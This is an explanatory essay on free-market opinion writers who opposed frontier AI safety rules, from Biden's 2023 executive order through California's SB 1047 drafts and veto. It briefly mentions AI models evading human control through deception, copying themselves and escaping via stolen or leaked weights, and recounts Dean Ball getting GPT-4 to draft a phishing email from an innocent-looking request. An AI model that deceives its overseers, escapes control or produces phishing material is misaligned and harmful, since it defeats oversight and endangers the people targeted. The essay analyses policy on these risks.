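# Free-market columnists against frontier AI safety bills, from Biden's 2023 order to SB 1047 and the laws of 2025

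## Frontier AI safety bills and the free-market writers who opposed them

Frontier AI safety bills place duties on developers of the most capable AI models to prevent disasters, rather than everyday harms such as biased hiring software. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was an early federal step in that direction. California's legislature passed the best-known state bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York then enacted narrower laws in 2025. Throughout this period, a loose group of free-market and libertarian opinion writers opposed such measures in the Wall Street Journal, Reason, the Orange County Register, the American Spectator, City Journal and policy newsletters. They argued that the laws would slow innovation, burden developers who release their models openly, and guard against harms that nobody had yet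 seen.

Many others opposed SB 1047 along with the columnists. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Kohler (2024) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and various industry associations among the bill's opponents, as well as the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li and two prominent California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. The columnists gave the existing case against the bill a philosophical basis and brought it to people who would never read a committee analysis.

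### Frontier models, FLOP and money

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis, describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. That description is too loose for a statute, which needs a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before it has built anything. Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but a developer knows in advance roughly how much computing it will buy.

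The laws measure the total computing used to train a model in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Engineers estimate this total as about six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26, which, as Kohler notes, it adapted from Biden's order. The bill also regulated computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days, if it ran at its theoretical peak, but real clusters run well below theirs.

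The law firm Akin Gump, in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), put the cost of a 10^26-operation training run at more than $100 million, so in early 2024 a compute test and a $100 million test would have covered much the same models. As computing gets cheaper, the compute test also covers models that cost less than $100 million to train. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, used this point against the bill in *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, an op-ed from before the August amendments. It called the threshold arbitrary and predicted that more and more small companies would cross it.

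The objection is a good one against a threshold based only on compute, but it fails against the bill that reached the governor. That bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It would not have covered a model trained with that many operations for $60 million. As computing prices fell, developers would have dropped out of the bill's coverage unless they spent the savings on bigger models.

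Training compute remains a crude proxy for danger because it doesn't measure what a model can do. A small, cleverly trained model could be more dangerous than a large, less capable one.

### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophic risk" in these laws means the risk of rare harm on a very large scale. SB 1047's own term was "critical harm", and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to the governor, lists four kinds:

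- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or for which it provides precise instructions;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a human did it;
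- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The drafters never defined "mass casualties", and the fourth item could be read broadly. But they did exclude some harms. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the bill did not cover a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook. Harm also did not count if someone combined the model with other software and the model did not contribute materially to the result.

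SB 1047 also left out most of the AI harms that people were reporting in 2024. Lofgren, whom Kohler quotes, complained that the bill dealt in "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks" and omitted misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who wrote the bill, answered that other bills covered those. The 2025 laws also focus on catastrophic harms, using their own definitions.

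### What SB 1047 required

The enrolled text is easiest to follow in the order in which a developer would have met it.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, its tests for whether the model or versions that other people made from it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a copy, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

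The bill let developers choose their own tests but required them to "consider" industry best practice and official guidance. According to Kohler, this was partly why Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation." The same flexibility meant developers had no checklist that would prove they had done enough.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to it. The bill barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

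California's SB 1047 would have required regular checks after a model's release. From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor would have examined each developer every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (its trained parameters), a critical failure of its controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for, but only if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

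The attorney general could sue over violations. The largest civil penalties were capped at 10 percent of the price of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that took $100 million of computing. These penalties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that only failed to publish its protocol risked an injunction but not these penalties. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

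The bill's "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies, meaning copies trained further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. A copy fine-tuned with less compute remained a derivative of the original.

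As passed, SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative when the tuning both stayed within 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes a cheap fine-tune by a hobbyist or a small criminal group, unless it qualified another way, such as by being combined with other software. It is hard to tell whether the drafters intended this. The bill also told courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which might have covered the cheap copies too. The governor vetoed the bill, so the courts never had to settle the question.

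The shutdown duty covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, so nobody had to be able to switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, continued over the duties to test for dangerous derivatives and to take reasonable care against them, which had no such limit.

### Twelve versions in seven months

Each column about SB 1047 addresses a particular draft of the bill. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces the official history, which lists twelve versions: the bill as introduced, five texts amended in the Senate, five amended in the Assembly, and the enrolled version.

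The California Legislature's February 2024 draft of SB 1047, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, differed from the final version in its basic logic. It required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for error and for later modifications. The developer certified that conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer could also make the determination if the new model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that had already qualified. A developer who could not make the determination could still train the model unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm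 remained, but had to meet the full set of duties.

The February draft also had no dollar threshold. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any other model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well. This performance test would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as training methods improved. The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in the spring still included it. By 19 July, when the law firm Orrick (2024) described the bill, the definition combined 10^26 operations with a cost of more than $100 million.

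Sources for the middle drafts include the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text of 16 April, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for a hearing on 18 June. Kohler's account and Bustamante's short note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), cover the August changes.

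| Date of text (2024) | Stage | Main features | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | More than 10^26 operations or similar performance; no dollar threshold; positive safety determination under penalty of perjury; Frontier Model Division | California Legislature |
| 20 March to 16 May | Five Senate amendments | Performance test still in place in the spring; "Systems" becomes "Models" in the title by 16 April | Senate Judiciary Committee; California Legislature |
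| 5 June to 3 July | Three Assembly amendments | $100 million test beside 10^26; June committee proposals to drop an exemption for models that developers could rule safe in advance, add a Board of Frontier Models and start audits in 2028 | Orrick; Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| 19 and 22 August | Two Assembly amendments | No Frontier Model Division; no perjury penalty; "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; narrower enforcement before harm occurs | Bustamante; Kohler |
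| 3 September | Enrolled | Both tests for newly trained models; $10 million floor for fine-tuning; audits from 2026; enforcement by the attorney general | California Legislature |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" matters a good deal, because developers would be answerable for their own conduct instead of having to vouch for an outcome. Kohler reports that some supporters considered the August text a watered-down compromise.

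The R Street op-ed warned that developers who guessed wrong about their models could face trial for perjury, and it attacked the Frontier Model Division's power to make rules and charge fees. The bill contained a perjury penalty and a Frontier Model Division until August, so those complaints were out of date by September. Other claims in the op-ed are harder to excuse. It said that the Division could use a "kill switch" on a developer's model at its sole discretion, but in both the February draft and the enrolled text, the developer builds the shutdown capability and writes down when it would use it.

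The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to the official history, but later votes were closer. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records 48 ayes and 16 noes on 28 August, with the other members of the 80-seat chamber not voting. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against the bill, and two Republicans voted for it. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

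Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give slightly different vote counts, 49–15 and 29–9. Members sometimes change their recorded votes later the same day (the *Journal* shows one doing so on another bill), which may fully explain the difference.

### Who the writers were

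The word "columnist" covers several different jobs here.

The Wall Street Journal employs its editorial writers and staff columnists. The editorial board's pieces are unsigned and represent the views of the paper's opinion section, while signed columns represent the views of their writers. The Journal also publishes outside contributors, whose employers are worth checking individually.

Magazine writers are a mix of staff editors and freelancers. Reason belongs to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian nonprofit. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, publishes City Journal. The American Spectator is a conservative magazine with a more combative house style than the other two.

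Dean Ball built his audience through a newsletter, Hyperdimensional, where he examined SB 1047 closely as the drafts changed. For much of 2024 he was also a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as an adviser on AI. He left that August and became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-minded think tank on the right.

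Steven Greenhut is the clearest case of a think-tank employee who also writes columns. In 2024 he was Western region director of the R Street Institute and sat on the editorial board of the Southern California News Group, which owns the Orange County Register. His columns ran in the Register, and he also wrote for Reason and the American Spectator. A Greenhut column and an R Street op-ed in another publication come from the same institution, which has a settled view of technology regulation. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it means they shouldn't be counted as two independent voices.

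### Permission and precaution

Most of these columns rest on the principle of permissionless innovation, which holds that the law should allow new technology by default and regulate it only after someone has shown harm. Adam Thierer, now a senior fellow at R Street, wrote the best-known defence of the idea in a 2014 book of that name. The standard example is the commercial internet. In the 1990s American policymakers let online shops, search engines and discussion sites open without a licence, and relied largely on general law to deal with fraud and other abuses as they appeared. Admirers of this policy credit it with much of the American lead in the industry.

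The opposing idea is the precautionary principle, which says that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proven the harm. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, while scientists were still working out what was thinning the ozone layer over Antarctica. The chemicals stay in the atmosphere so long that waiting for certainty could have meant decades of damage.

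Permissionless innovation depends on learning from mistakes, so society must be able to absorb the first one. Precaution can do harm that is hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients whom an undeveloped drug would have helped. Both sides could accept that each principle has its weakness and still disagree about AI, because they disagree about which example it resembles.

R Street classed SB 1047 as precautionary regulation. It described a regime of "requiring permission from the state at every turn", with new models presumed dangerous until someone certified otherwise. The presumption of danger is a reasonable description of the February draft, in which a developer had to rule out danger to escape the heavier duties. The claim about permission is overstated, because the developer made that determination itself and filed a certificate, and the draft did not require a licence from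 the Division to train a model.

By September the bill had moved some way towards ordinary negligence law. California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, and the enrolled text applied a similar standard to critical harms. The bill was still precautionary, because it required paperwork and audits, and let the attorney general seek an injunction, before any injury occurred. A consistent believer in permissionless innovation could still object to this early intervention, but not on the ground that the bill created a permit system.

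### Six answers to a catastrophic-risk claim

If a bill's supporters claim that a future model could help someone build a biological weapon, a writer who opposes the bill can answer in six ways. Many columns use more than one.

- Pass over it. The writer discusses compliance costs and competition with China and never tells readers which harms the bill is meant to prevent. This can be a matter of space. It still leaves readers with the costs and no idea of what they might be buying.
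- Call it fiction. The scenario belongs to the cinema, and the people who worry about it have confused the two. The answer is quick and often funny, and it works better against a robot uprising than against a cyberattack on a power grid.
- Call it unproven. Lofgren took this line when she spoke of requirements resting on the "underdeveloped science" of AI safety. It is a factual claim about the state of the evidence, so it can expire. Anthropic, an AI developer that gave the amended bill measured support, told California in 2024 that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.
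- Question who makes it. The warning comes from companies that want to burden their rivals, or from activists with wealthy donors. Motives are a good reason to check a claim carefully, but a self-interested person can be right about a virus.
- Accept it, but assign it to another authority or another law. OpenAI argued that weapons risks were a federal matter, and others would rely on existing criminal and liability law. The strength of this answer depends on whether the other authority acts. Wiener, for his part, said that he would welcome strong federal legislation that displaced his bill.
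- Say that the bill would make it worse. A law might drive research to less careful countries, for instance, or deprive defenders of the open models they use to find security holes. Here the writer takes the catastrophe seriously and turns it against the bill, which requires an account of how the law would raise the danger.

R Street granted that AI "could pose some risk" but said that existing laws could deal with most individual risks. It also warned that the bill would push small developers towards closed models from the largest companies and send innovation to China. These warnings were about harm to competition and economic growth. R Street did not argue that the bill would make a weapons attack or a crippling cyberattack more likely.

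## The Wall Street Journal's opinion pages, from Biden's executive order to SB 1047

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. In March 2024 the Journal published an op-ed by Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm opposing the order.

### What the order asked of frontier developers

Much of the order concerned discrimination, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 dealt with the most capable models, which the order called "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Its three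 examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from using those abilities.

The order also set the computing threshold that SB 1047 later adapted. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

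Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

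Section 4.2 required a company to report test results showing that its model could help with a biological weapon, but did not stop the company from releasing the model. It also did not require a licence or set a safety standard that models had to meet. SB 1047 went considerably further by barring unreasonably risky releases.

Biden used existing laws instead of asking Congress for a new one. He required the reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and question private industry for national defence. Under another emergency-powers law, he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

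An order made this way is easy to undo. Cruz tried first, with an amendment in the Senate Commerce Committee on 31 July 2024. It failed by 14 votes to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The order had lasted less than fifteen months when President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

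### The Cruz and Gramm op-ed

"Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash", by Cruz and Gramm (2024), appeared on 25 March. Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, and Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was a visiting scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Both are politicians who wrote as outside contributors, not as columnists or on behalf of the editorial board.

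The argument is that new technology makes a country rich only if people are free to build businesses on it. In 1997 the Clinton administration promised to let the private sector lead on the internet and to avoid "undue restrictions" on electronic commerce, and an enormous boom followed. On this view, Biden was doing the opposite with AI, and his policy would slow its development, raise the cost of its benefits and weaken America's lead.

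Cruz and Gramm described the order poorly in several places. They quoted a commitment to "govern the development and use of AI", but the phrase in the order's statement of policy is "advance and govern". They wrote that AI development must be consistent with the administration's dedication to equity and civil rights, but the order applies that requirement to AI *policies*. In the copy reprinted by the website Point of View, they also quoted the order as wanting AI "built through collective bargains on the views of workers", which merges two sentences. One gives workers a seat at the table, "including through collective bargaining", and the other expresses the hope that the next steps in AI will build on the views of workers, unions, educators and employers. Both come from a list of principles for federal agencies and placed no duty on developers.

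Cruz and Gramm also cite the phrase "post-deployment performance monitoring", from the same list, as proof that government controls would be permanent. In context, it means checking that a system still works properly after release. They likened the order's "impact assessments" to reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which federal agencies must complete before approving many building projects. Section 4.2 contains no such review, and it required frontier developers to submit reports without having to wait for an answer.

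The op-ed's argument about the Defense Production Act is stronger. Cruz and Gramm called it a frightening precedent to use a law meant for temporary emergencies to intervene in AI permanently. People with a milder opinion of the order shared this worry. *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis in November 2023, judged the order a "mixed bag" that held back from the most aggressive proposals, but found that its use of the act "surely strains the law's intent" and let the president go around Congress. This objection is to how Biden imposed the reporting rule, so it would not apply if Congress passed the same rule.

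Cruz and Gramm also attributed the order to "special-interest rent-seeking", meaning the pursuit of money or advantage through politics instead of through better products. They quoted union leaders and an activist who had used Senator Chuck Schumer's forums to ask for a say in AI. The quotations show that these groups wanted influence, but not that anyone wrote section 4.2 to please them, and it is hard to see what a teachers' union would gain from a report on the security of model weights. Cruz and Gramm added that some established AI companies "no doubt" welcomed the rules as a way to keep out competitors, but gave no example.

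The op-ed never mentions catastrophic risk. It says Biden forced companies to share "proprietary data" with the Commerce Department, but not that the data included tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It does discuss bias, stereotyping, falsehoods and racism, and argues that all of these harms are older than AI. It compares regulating AI to prevent discrimination to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the do-not-call registry. This is a decent analogy, because the law can punish an employer who uses software to discriminate without regulating the software. Punishment works much less well for a weapon that kills thousands of people, because it comes too late.

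Cruz did address catastrophe elsewhere. In a hearing statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and insisted that AI is code written by humans, who are responsible for how they use it. But two of the order's three examples were about humans misusing a model, so this describes the problem more than it answers it. At the July 2024 session, in remarks published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and accused AI companies of exaggerating them to win protection from competitors. He then named cybersecurity vulnerabilities as a risk that Congress could guard against now, but the order had asked developers for exactly that kind of information.

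The free-market case could address catastrophe. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sent a statement to the hearing where Cruz made the Terminator remark. It asked policymakers to aim regulation at specific harms or applications "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". This demanding test at least gives the two sides something to argue about, though section 4.2 might well fail it, since nobody claimed that a mass-casualty attack was highly likely.

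### Was the 1990s internet a good precedent?

The historical claim is that Clinton's restraint produced the boom. The most detailed reply comes from Jakub Kraus, a journalist who had worked at the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety legislation. In *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Kraus (2026) accepted that the claim "carries weight". Congress shielded online platforms from liability for what their users posted and temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access. But the government also intervened, sometimes quite heavily. It brought an antitrust case against Microsoft, set privacy rules for websites used by children, and passed a copyright law that regulated in some places and deregulated in others. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Cruz and Gramm praise, required established local telephone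 companies to open their networks to competitors.

Cruz has used Europe as a comparison, arguing that the European Union regulated early and fell behind. The comparison would help his case a lot if it were right, because a boom in one country can't show what would have happened there under different rules. Kraus objected that most of the major European rules arrived after the American companies were already dominant, though a few, such as a 2002 privacy directive, came early enough to matter. He also pointed out that a European company expanding across the EU must deal with many languages and 27 national sets of rules. Differences among national rules support a case for uniform law, which is separate from the case for having little law.

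Even the Clinton principles allow a reporting rule. Their warnings are against "undue" restrictions and "unnecessary" regulations, so a critic who relies on them has to show that a particular rule is undue or unnecessary. Cruz and Gramm did this for the Defense Production Act and, to some extent, for the discrimination rules, but not for reports on dangerous capabilities, because they never said what the reports were for.

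The op-ed also assumes that AI resembles the internet in the relevant ways. Both technologies do have uses across the whole economy, and American firms took the lead in both, but the comparison is weaker where section 4.2 applied. Society could easily absorb the failure of an online bookshop in 1997, whereas the order was concerned with a model that might give a small group the skills of a weapons laboratory. Dean Ball later came to think that AI differs from earlier software.

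Cruz has since moved somewhat away from the comparison. At two later events described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he predicted that AI would be "even more transformative than the internet". If so, delay would do more harm, as he would argue, but so would mistakes. He still cited the internet as proof that his approach works in *Will AI's Future Be American?*, an op-ed for his bill to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. By then he was also campaigning against state AI laws.

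Kraus answered the remaining claim, that regulation would forfeit the boom, by arguing that some rules make American AI stronger. His examples are the CHIPS Act, which supports chip manufacturing in the United States, and a proposal by Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, to require location tracking in advanced chips so that officials can enforce export controls. He added that constraints on AI companies might encourage work on safety and so raise public trust and adoption. These examples refute the idea that every new rule weakens the industry, but they offer less support for Biden's order. The CHIPS Act mostly provides funding, Cotton's proposal regulates chips rather than model developers, and the point about trust is a guess. Kraus also conceded that AI regulation harms people when it slows innovation.

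Cruz and Gramm warned of thousands of smaller companies facing unnecessary barriers. The main threshold in section 4.2 was a training run of 10^26 operations. Akin Gump put the 2024 price of such a run at more than $100 million, so very few small companies would have crossed it. The biological threshold was much lower, at 10^23 operations. At the same price per operation, that run would cost roughly $100,000, which a university laboratory or a young biotech company could afford. Commerce could also change the technical conditions. Cruz and Gramm could have used these two features to make a serious case for small developers, but their op-ed mentioned neither. The order did not last long enough to test their prediction about growth.

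In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models, which gives the government limited access to them before release and explicitly rules out licences or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline had allowed 90 days for assessing the models. The Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary and finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The new order therefore avoids the compulsion that Cruz and Gramm objected to and takes up the security concern that they left out.

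### The Journal's columnists

The Journal keeps most of its opinion writing behind a paywall, so an account drawn from reprints and extracts is partial. Three more pieces are open to readers at least in part, but they do not show what the editorial board, or the columnists Holman Jenkins and Allysia Finley, thought of Biden's order, SB 1047 or SB 53. The Cruz and Gramm op-ed does not mention SB 1047, though it came out nearly seven weeks after Wiener introduced the bill.

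Andy Kessler, a Journal columnist, wrote a piece doubting that AI will ever think. The extracts in National Review's *AI* are about artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, not any bill. Kessler argued that computers win in worlds with fixed rules, such as chess, while human life has almost unlimited choices. Using an estimate that people make 35,000 conscious decisions a day, he calculated that a computer would need roughly 35,000 factorial moves (35,000 × 34,999 × 34,998 and so on down to 1), or more than 10^100,000, to emulate one person.

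Kessler's arithmetic is right, but a factorial counts the orders in which someone could arrange 35,000 different items. No person works through those arrangements to get through a day, so a machine that imitates a person needn't either. Kessler's own example of Go shows this. The board has around 10^170 legal positions, far too many for any computer to examine, yet a Google program beat the best human players by learning which moves were worth examining. Kessler also granted that AI "will outpace humans in many areas". Those abilities are what matter for a frontier AI law, because a model doesn't need an inner life to help an attacker break into a power company.

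To Vima's *Don't Let AI Fears Ruin Christmas*, which the Greek newspaper ran unsigned in its Wall Street Journal section, makes fun of the press's predictions of doom, comparing them to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips fills the world with them. Its serious point is that AI will have to prove itself on television recommendations and drug side effects before anyone trusts it with weapons, just as an electric switch has to prove itself millions of times in ordinary equipment before anyone puts it in a nuclear power station.

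This is a good reason to expect caution from careful buyers, but it offers less reassurance about everyone else. A general-purpose model has knowledge of both television and viruses from the start, and someone who wants to misuse its knowledge of viruses will not wait for a long record of success with television. The switch also fits the argument poorly, because nuclear regulators require power stations to prove that safety equipment works. The column concedes that if AI threatens human survival, it will probably do so together with another danger such as nuclear weapons or genetic engineering. The order's first example, a model that helps non-experts make such weapons, combines AI with another danger in this way.

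Jason Riley, a Journal columnist and senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, begins *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies* with AI's disappointing results so far. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks and add around 1 percent to the world economy over ten years. According to the summary above the column, AI does not justify "draconian regulations".

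Riley's premise is hard to reconcile with the one in the Cruz and Gramm op-ed. If AI adds 1 percent to the economy in a decade, a rule that slows it a little would do very little economic harm, and there is no second internet boom to lose. If AI is as important as Cruz believes, delay could do great economic harm, but a technology that powerful is also more likely to be dangerous in the wrong hands. AI's average effect on the economy can't settle the matter in any case, because a model that disappoints all its investors could still explain to the wrong person how to make a virus spread.

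## Dean Ball's case against SB 1047 and his later position

Dean Ball read SB 1047 closely and quoted it at length, whereas Cruz and Gramm wrote about Biden's order without discussing its rules on dangerous models. Ball published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in the week of February 2024 when Wiener introduced the bill. At the time, he worked on state and local policy at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He warned readers that he was not a lawyer, and that his argument assumed open-source AI was good for both innovation and safety.

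Ball opened by claiming that the bill would "apply the precautionary principle to all AI development" and would in effect outlaw all new open-source models, possibly throughout the United States. Both claims go too far, though each has some basis.

### Did the bill cover all AI development?

The bill applied only to covered models, not all models. Ball quoted the definition and argued that it would cover more models over time. The February draft's performance test ignored cost, and Ball pointed out that small open models were already matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with a fraction of its parameters. If that continued, start-ups with modest budgets would be able to match the frontier models of 2024 and become subject to the bill's duties. He also noted that a second clause covered models of "otherwise similar general capability" but didn't specify what they had to be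 similar to.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and worries far more than Ball does about human extinction, replied within days in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024). He thought the definition clearly covered only frontier models. By his count, it would cover at most three existing models (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude), none of them open. He added that Mistral and Meta might have to worry later, but small start-ups would not.

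Ball answered in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that he was talking about the years to come. He also noted that Mistral was itself a start-up, less than a year old and probably with fewer than 50 employees.

Ball had the stronger argument here, because a law has to work beyond its first year. Wiener met the objection in June by dropping the performance test and adding the $100 million threshold. Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that industry lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims" had bullied Wiener into the change. He had a point about safety, since a cheap model is no less dangerous than an equally capable expensive one. Ball was worried about who would bear the burden, and a cost threshold addresses that concern but exempts some capable models.

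### Precaution before training

Mowshowitz also denied that the bill imposed precautions before training. He thought a developer who could not show in advance that a model was safe only had to wait and certify it afterwards. Ball correctly replied that the bill did impose such precautions, and he quoted its text. "Before initiating training", such a developer had to secure the model, build a way to shut it down and implement all "covered guidance", among other duties. The developer also could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

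Ball described the duties less accurately. In his February post, he called them a regulatory process that might take months or years, but no official had to approve anything before training began. He also described "covered guidance" as anything recommended by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the state or various experts. Mowshowitz pointed out that the text referred to "applicable" guidance and industry best practice. Even so, the original bill required developers to implement all of it, whereas the enrolled bill only required them to consider it.

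The best part of Ball's post concerns the "positive safety determination", which required a company to rule out hazardous capabilities in a model it had not yet built. Ball thought this test was unworkable because developers can forecast a model's benchmark scores fairly well, but not every specific thing it will be able to do. Mowshowitz largely agreed about the limits of forecasting, writing that if a model is worth training "you likely cannot actually know its safety in advance", but he took this as a reason for precautions.

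As an example, Ball got GPT-4 to write a phishing email telling the staff of a wastewater plant to reset their passwords. His prompt was a request in broken English from a supposed IT director. A hacker would only have needed to add a malicious link. The example shows how innocent a harmful request can look, but it is a poor test of this bill. In a passage Ball had quoted a few paragraphs earlier, the bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the bill's critical harms would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Anyone with decent English could have written the email without one.

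Ball's comparison with computers is harder to dismiss. Apple cannot guarantee that nobody will use a MacBook for a serious crime, and no one expects it to. Commenters on Mowshowitz's post debated the same idea using chainsaws and bazookas as examples. Chainsaw makers don't have to prove that their customers are harmless, but the law restricts bazookas because the risk of misuse is unreasonable. One commenter concluded that someone must test a given model to find out which of the two it resembles. The disagreement was then about who should do the testing, and when.

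The spring amendments softened the test. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the change from "reasonably exclude" to "provide reasonable assurance". By June, the committee analysis included a proposal to drop the advance exemption.

### Felonies for honest mistakes

Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, because the bill required certification under penalty of perjury. Perjury usually requires knowingly making a false statement. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz summarised the draft's penalties as fines for failing to meet the bill's duties and perjury for lying on purpose.

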